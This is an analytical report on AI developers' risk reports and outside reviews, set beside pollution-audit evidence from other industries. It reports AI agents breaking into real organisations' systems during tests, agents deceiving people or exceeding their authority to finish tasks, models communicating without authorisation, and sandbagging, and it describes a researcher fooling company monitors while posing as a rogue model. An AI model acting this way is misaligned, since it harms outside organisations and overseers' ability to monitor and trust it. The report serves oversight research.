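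Because the fault had also disabled logging, Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to examine everything people had typed during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

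The search is reassuring but incomplete. Anthropic itself considered red-teaming a plausible cover for a malicious contractor, yet its staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If about 35 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. Staff could have removed this uncertainty by reading the other 348, but they would still have depended on Sonnet 5 to flag the right transcripts.

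In August, Anthropic also decided that its February rating of the risk from its models in this category of chemical and biological weapons should have been "low" rather than "very low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Publishing the correction was still better than using a different rating in the new report without acknowledging the change. Anthropic added that the discovery had made it think there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

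Anthropic did not know about the fault when it published the February report. It found the fault in April and disclosed it in the middle of August, about four months later. Anyone who read the February report in June would have seen the risk rated very low, although Anthropic already had information that would lead it to withdraw that rating. The company may have needed some of the time to search the transcripts, and its policy did not require it to publish sooner.

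Anthropic took just as long to disclose a second problem on the contractor platforms. In April an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological-weapons filters. Anthropic says that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took the model itself or reached customer data.

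Anthropic also described some of its own questionable practices. In Mowshowitz's summary, these included running agents with access to sensitive resources but no monitoring or restrictions, and training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He interprets the disclosures favourably on the assumption that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst, which outsiders cannot check from the report.

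Anthropic's August conclusions are harder to compare with February's because the company changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Constantin, the August report concludes that Anthropic's models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Someone who read only that the models were below the threshold in both reports would not realise that it had changed. Mowshowitz considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help.

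Anthropic did not disclose everything it knew. Before publication, it gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked the model whether the draft omitted, misrepresented or over-redacted anything. In a 24-minute review, the model judged the section it examined to be candid overall, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted all of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when a less detailed account could have been safe to publish.

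Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair, and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the ones that did not concern the redaction in greater detail. A deadline can therefore make a report less complete. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in 2024, when it said that short intervals led to rushed tests. The review is not independent evidence, because an Anthropic model assessed Anthropic's account of its own models. But that model had access to far more internal material than readers of the public report, who can learn from its objections that the redactions hide something relevant.

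### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers discovered that models had affected real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

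The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, as US Representative Greg Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. Casar (2026) takes the dates from Anthropic's own reply to Congress. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that when Anthropic published its account, it had not yet contacted one of the organisations.

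These incidents were rare among the tests Anthropic examined. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved, or about one in 23,500, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes in his blog post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Four of the six affected the same organisation. An auditor who read a random sample of 10,000 runs, which would already be a great deal of work, would have had about a 65% chance of seeing none of the six.

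On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and which it found in August. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's full AI-run search had overlooked it among the original 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents. This makes a large number of further incidents unlikely, but searching more transcripts would not correct any weakness the two searches share.

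Anthropic published the August Risk Report between these two disclosures. The report's coverage date was 15 July, eight days before the company started looking for breaches, so its policy did not require it to guarantee a complete account of them. Anthropic considered the first three breaches anyway when it raised its rating for misalignment risk. But it attributed the increase to greater uncertainty and said its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low".

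Mowshowitz thinks the incidents damage Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were seriously misaligned. That argument relies partly on automated monitoring of transcripts, yet Anthropic did not notice models breaking into real organisations until another company's disclosure prompted it to look. The objection is strong against any claim that Anthropic would notice quickly, but weaker against the claim that it would notice eventually, or that it monitors everyday internal use better than it monitored these tests. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the report's main threat models, which cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

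OpenAI's most serious incident was an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July and announced it the next day.

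Outside testers had similar problems. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed two cases (OpenAI, 2026). In one, AISI gave models internet access for a test on simulated networks, and some of them used real outside accounts and services. Two of the 19 such events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In the other case, the testing company Irregular misconfigured a test that was meant to be offline, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

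The table lists these incidents and the two failures on Anthropic's contractor platforms alongside the scheduled reports. OpenAI has no public report with a fixed due date that is equivalent to the Risk Report.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the developer disclosed it | Nearest public scheduled report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: filters off on contractor platforms | May 2025 to April 2026 | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | February report omitted it; August report disclosed it |
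| Anthropic: contractors used models without permission | Several weeks in spring 2026 | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | August report disclosed it |
| Anthropic: fourth unauthorised access | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | February report came out before Anthropic knew |
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April 2026 | Between 23 and 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | August report took them into account |
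| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | None |
| OpenAI: model went beyond AISI's test | After 25 July 2026 | 3 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |
| OpenAI: model attacked a website in Irregular's test | OpenAI gave no date | 29 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |

Most of the delay in disclosing the cyber incidents came before the developers knew about them. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its first three breaches, then at most a week to publish it. It took about seven months to discover the January incident and disclosed it between nine and 39 days later, depending on when in August it made the discovery. OpenAI published within a day of discovering its agents' connection to the Hugging Face attack. More frequent scheduled reports would therefore have done almost nothing to speed up these disclosures.

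Anthropic knew about the safeguard failure on the contractor platforms for about four months before it published. A rule requiring it to disclose serious safeguard failures within 30 days could have moved disclosure up to May. Shortening the eleven months before Anthropic knew would have required better checks on whether its filters were running.

The difference may be due to who else knew. The breaches had victims outside the company, whom Anthropic had to contact and who could have gone public themselves. The disabled filters had no identifiable victim, and few outsiders could have noticed the failure. Anthropic might have disclosed it even if no report had been due, but it would have had less reason to. Seven incidents at two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that scheduled reports are most useful for faults that outsiders would not otherwise hear about.

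Faster discovery depends more on monitoring. AISI started its test on 25 July, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed in the transcripts for months because nobody had looked for them. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable models as agents.

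Casar complains that Anthropic did not release its logs or tell Congress how often in the past year models used internally had exceeded their authorised limits. On 2 September he asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic had already found a fourth, which it disclosed a week later. He also notes that outsiders cannot test Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breaches.

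Anthropic has since reproduced one of the scenarios in a simulation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company considers concerning. They took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had also concluded, wrongly, that it was in a simulation.

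A report can also omit a problem because the employees who know about it haven't told the people writing the report. According to Casar's summary of OpenAI's August report, an OpenAI team noticed models communicating without authorisation in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the company did not escalate the warning. If OpenAI had published a scheduled report in June, its writers could have left this out in good faith because nobody had told them. An outside reviewer who saw only the draft and its supporting evidence would have missed it too. To find it, the reviewer would have needed to question the team or search its records.

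## External reviews of developers' risk reports

METR, the non-profit evaluator that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its access has varied widely, from reading a single internal document for one review to spending 11 weeks with internal data and staff for another. In its review of the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report, METR traced one reassuring sentence back to the survey answers it was based on.

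### How 16 answers became one sentence

In its risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument began with the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best, so it concluded that the risk from automated research of any kind was very low.

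The company could no longer use its tests to settle the claim about entry-level researchers, because its models had saturated most of them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

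Eleven employees chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic questioned the five again by direct message and said afterwards that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them ended up answering "unlikely". The fifth never answered directly, although Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

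METR suggested a more accurate version, in which 15 participants put the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. Even that version is weak reassurance, because an employee who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw a chance of one in a thousand.

The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic may well be right that the five had misunderstood the question, but some of the other 11 may have too, and nobody asked them again. Rechecking only the alarming answers cannot catch any that were wrongly reassuring. METR added that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

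The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. Its title included "ASL 4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and its opening line described employees' answers as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

### Which flaws an outsider could have found

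METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change a report's key conclusion, significant if it adds meaningful uncertainty but does not overturn the conclusion, and critical if it is likely to affect the conclusion. It found no critical issues here. The table groups the issues by which property of the report they weaken.

| Flaw | Property it damages | METR's rating | Could a reader of Anthropic's public documents find it? |
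|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Accuracy | Significant | No, Anthropic told METR privately |
| The report omitted the word "modest" when describing the assumed improvements | Accuracy | Minor | No, this takes the questionnaire |
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Validity | Significant | No, this takes the questionnaire |
| The title and wording pointed towards a low answer | Validity | Minor | No, this takes the questionnaire |
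| Anthropic questioned only the five worrying respondents again | Validity | Minor | Yes, from the Opus 4.6 system card |
| Only 16 people answered | Validity | Minor | Yes |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do for their own work | Validity | Significant | Yes |
| Research could speed up greatly before AI fully automates it | Inference | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research is a good early proxy for other fields | Inference | Significant | Yes |

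A careful outsider could have found both flaws in the inference and some of the doubts about validity, but neither of the inaccuracies. Publishing the questionnaire would have taken Anthropic very little effort and would have exposed three of the four hidden flaws. The questionnaire is also the report's main omission, along with details of how long the 16 employees had used the model.

The miscounted answer was discovered only because Anthropic disclosed to METR what one employee had and had not replied. If Anthropic had instead sent a table of final answers showing 16 at "unlikely", METR would have had no reason to doubt it.

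METR doubts staff judgement because its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity left it sceptical that people answer such surveys accurately. It especially doubts that employees who have spent little time with a model can estimate the most it could do with better tools. Surveying more people would not fix this if everyone's estimates were wrong in the same direction.

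### Agreement on other evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". If METR had relied only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. Customers had also been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

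METR's ratings of the separate steps show where the argument was weak. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to consider the risk low. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, the work would not be fully automated, but progress could still become much faster, with many of the same dangers as full automation.

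METR agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but finds Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. The agreement matters more for judging whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, and the criticism matters more for judging how far to trust the next Risk Report, since Anthropic could reuse its methods on a model for which the conclusion is false.

By May, METR could also consider months of uneventful public use. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided in February to release the model, so it could not have justified the decision. A model used only inside the company, as Anthropic plans for Model 2, builds up no public record, so a reviewer would have to rely much more on the developer's evidence, which METR found inadequate in this review.

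METR recommended adding a survey answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting employees give any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on the inputs to AI research. A company of Anthropic's size could make all of these changes at little expense.

METR wrote two versions of the review. The updated one assumes that Anthropic would restore the word "modest" and disclose the missing answer, so it drops those two issues and finds nothing wrong with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR (2026) recommends the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The original is also better evidence of how reliable Anthropic's reports are before anyone corrects them.

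### Nine weeks and a veto

METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The February report did not cover that model, so METR's agreement with the report did not apply to it.

Some of those nine weeks were spent on exchanges that improved the review. METR received the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, which made it somewhat less worried. A faster review might have missed the miscounted answer. One way to reduce the delay is for the reviewer to start while the developer is still drafting.

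Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it made no redactions. The veto could still have influenced what METR was willing to write, which nobody can measure from the outside. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so readers could have suspected a veto if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a review altogether.

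### Earlier reviews of sabotage risk

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Examples include corrupting the training data of successor models and planting a back door in code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic published it with an internal review and METR's review, as practice for obligations it might later take on. A later report covered Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March 2026.

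METR had good access both times. For the pilot, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists access to unredacted drafts, samples of data from alignment tests, a critical review by another Anthropic team and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, though METR could not publish the answers. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. For Opus 4.6, METR again saw the unredacted report and an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

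METR saw the unredacted text, so it could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. It found those in the pilot report justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of some redacted evidence about how much its models had changed between generations. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and thought that none hid much the public needed, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage.

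METR agreed with the conclusion of both reports that the risk was very low, but for partly different reasons. In 2025 it thought Opus 4 was too limited to be a serious danger, even if Anthropic was overconfident in some of its arguments. By 2026 one of its two main objections was the lack of convincing limits on the model's abilities. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

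The main dispute over the pilot report concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so staff would probably notice dangerous plans. METR replied that a model might not need to write down simple misaligned reasoning. It might act on something more like instinct, which Anthropic's tests would not necessarily reveal. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly lowered its confidence.

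Anthropic had also claimed that Opus 4 would not benefit from hiding its abilities, since people trust a capable model with more work and so give it more opportunities for sabotage. METR disagreed, arguing that a model might do better to look weak and wait for a more powerful successor or a better chance.

METR's other main objection in the case of Opus 4.6 was to the alignment tests. They had missed some mild misbehaviour, and evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. METR inferred that the tests might also have missed other misbehaviour, some of it possibly worse. It was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was again a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities.

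The reviews led to corrections. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 are new, so Anthropic resolved at least 11 of the original 23, and probably more. The corrections improved the report, but without METR's count, readers would not have known how many problems the draft contained.

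Anthropic resolved other issues by giving METR information that was not in the report. One issue concerned an automated scan for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had then done a basic manual check of those. This lowered METR's concern, but people who read only Anthropic's report would not have known about the failure or the check.

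Anthropic also told METR about problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at deception but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

These reviews depended on Anthropic answering truthfully. METR could compare documents and ask for details, but it usually could not check the company's account against its records. Such reviews work well for finding honest mistakes and weak arguments, but much less well when a developer wants to mislead.

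### Four companies in one assessment

METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without starting from a developer's report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

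METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large operation from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

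When it assessed the agents' means, METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

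The evidence on motive was mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to tests of models' tendencies and staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on incidents. This partly answers Redwood Research's concern that models recognise many of the tests.

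A different weakness of relying on incidents is that METR could count only those that somebody had noticed. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in by one of its models until August, so the company could not have told METR about it that spring.

To study models' opportunity to misbehave, METR drew on an exercise in which one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. The models METR examined needed to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. Anthropic might have found the same thing by testing its own monitors, but an outsider had less reason to test them leniently.

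METR had more control over publication than it had in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments.

The companies could still influence what readers learned. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. xAI, for example, might be absent because it was never invited, refused to join or withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

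METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with companies affected the terms it offered and how hard it resisted redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those choices may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they make the assessment less useful to someone who wants to know which company is safest.

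The companies also volunteered. Developers that have something to hide, or can't afford to assign staff to the work, are less likely to volunteer. The findings therefore describe four large companies that were willing to take part, and the situation elsewhere may be worse.

The assessment covered companies over a fixed period rather than individual models at release. METR designed it to be repeated periodically and tentatively planned another for late 2026. This approach suits scheduled reporting well because the danger from internal use can change between releases.

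### Reviews of the August 2026 report

METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The lighter one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. As before, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

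A review of this kind can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence in the internal report, but it can find little that the report leaves out. This one also came out on 20 October, 97 days after the report's coverage date of 15 July.

METR had far more information for its review of the section on automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL also quotes the review's statement that the public report "overall understates the level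 of acceleration that was occurring".

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have taken specific steps to monitor its internal AI development and make its models harder to steal. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. If METR's doubt is justified, the report was right about the risk of catastrophe but may have been wrong about whether stronger precautions were due.

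A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a more recent period. Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate was about double the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, Rodriguez reports.

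These figures show why METR wrote "plausible" rather than something firmer. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly below the threshold as Rodriguez describes it. The uncertainty range extends well to either side. The estimate is also for October, whereas the review concerns the models Anthropic had in July.

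Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than METR's published view of the July models. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She had read the study and Anthropic's policy, and thought that as of the autumn the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Outsiders could not have reached the same estimate from public models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores can be read as a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. The Indian Express reports that there were three unreleased models and that Anthropic finished training two of them after the August report's coverage date.

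The study also supports METR's objection to the February report. METR had argued that research could speed up dangerously before AI fully automated it, and in November it found that the pace had doubled while people were still in charge of the work. Anthropic's question about replacing an entry-level researcher would have been a poor way to detect this speedup, since a company can make much faster progress without replacing anyone.

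The evidence again included staff opinions. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but overall progress had only doubled. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify METR's caution about using such estimates to rule a risk in or out.

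METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions matter more here because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. Some readers might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, but they cannot see it. They have to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying on Anthropic's, but they still cannot check it.

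Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company with commercial secrets to protect. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

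McCandlish wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's November findings do not cover the break-ins by AI agents earlier in the year, which The Indian Express says are the subject of a separate METR investigation.

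## Field evidence from other industries that report on themselves

Scheduled safety reports from AI developers are so new that nobody has measured how often they mislead. Factories, drug companies and nuclear operators have reported on themselves for decades, and in some of these industries researchers have compared the reports with independent measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. An audit team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and wastewater, and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules are strict. Teams need recertification every two years, a firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify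 auditors who file false reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator. There were signs before the experiment that the audit system worked badly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the samples.

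The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

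Near the end, the researchers ran the same back-checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors who made up a reading apparently chose one that would pass without looking too good.

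Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

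These figures allow an estimate of real pass rates to compare with the invented ones in the earlier Bayes' rule example, where a developer passed 60% of unsafe systems. About 44% of the back-checks under the old system were over the limit. If false passes made up 29% of all readings, auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that should have failed. The same calculation for the new system gives at least 14%. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that a reading was actually within the limit by at most about 1.5 when the factory had chosen the auditor, and by at most about 7 when the auditor was assigned.

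More honest reports also led to less pollution. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories cleaned up where an honest report was most likely to bring severe punishment. An accurate report on an AI model may likewise change little if it has no consequences.

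The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Some would probably not work alone. If auditors were paid centrally but not assigned to factories, a factory could still choose a lenient one, and if they were paid more but their work was not back-checked, they could take the money without auditing more accurately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not establish that a single reform, such as paying AI developers' auditors from a common fund, would work on its own.

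The conflict of interest exists in AI too, where Anthropic could have vetoed several of METR's reviews, but the remedy is harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later, whereas a second reviewer of an AI developer would need the same internal access as the first, and the two might honestly disagree about ambiguous evidence. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can assess a frontier AI company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases where auditors must first learn a client's affairs, which would suit AI better than a new reviewer for every report.

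Assigned auditors may also become too friendly with the organisations they check. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies Chinese cities whose air-monitoring stations are run by assigned private firms. It finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs a related contract with its assigned firm. One explanation is that cities use other business to buy favourable readings. Duflo and colleagues, who followed their own reform for only two years, also worried that the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

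### Air monitors with a published calendar

Factories in both groups of the Gujarat experiment knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) measured what happens when inspection dates are public, using data from the air-quality monitors that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to enforce limits on fine particles.

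Many of these monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to fit, remove and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites run only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. At the end of each year, the EPA publishes a calendar of the next year's monitoring days. Counties that exceed the limits face expensive restrictions on their factories and can lose federal money for roads.

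To estimate how clean the air was when the monitors were off, Zou used images from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. The images show how much sunlight the particles in the air block. His data covered 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. No natural process follows the EPA's six-day monitoring schedule, so any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days probably comes from people responding to that schedule.

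Where the EPA monitored the air one day in six, it held 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly constant over the five unmonitored days. Zou found no such pattern near monitors that ran every day, or near monitors on the same six-day calendar whose readings had no regulatory consequences. He also followed 490 sites where the one-day-in-six monitoring ended, and found that the gap then disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days.

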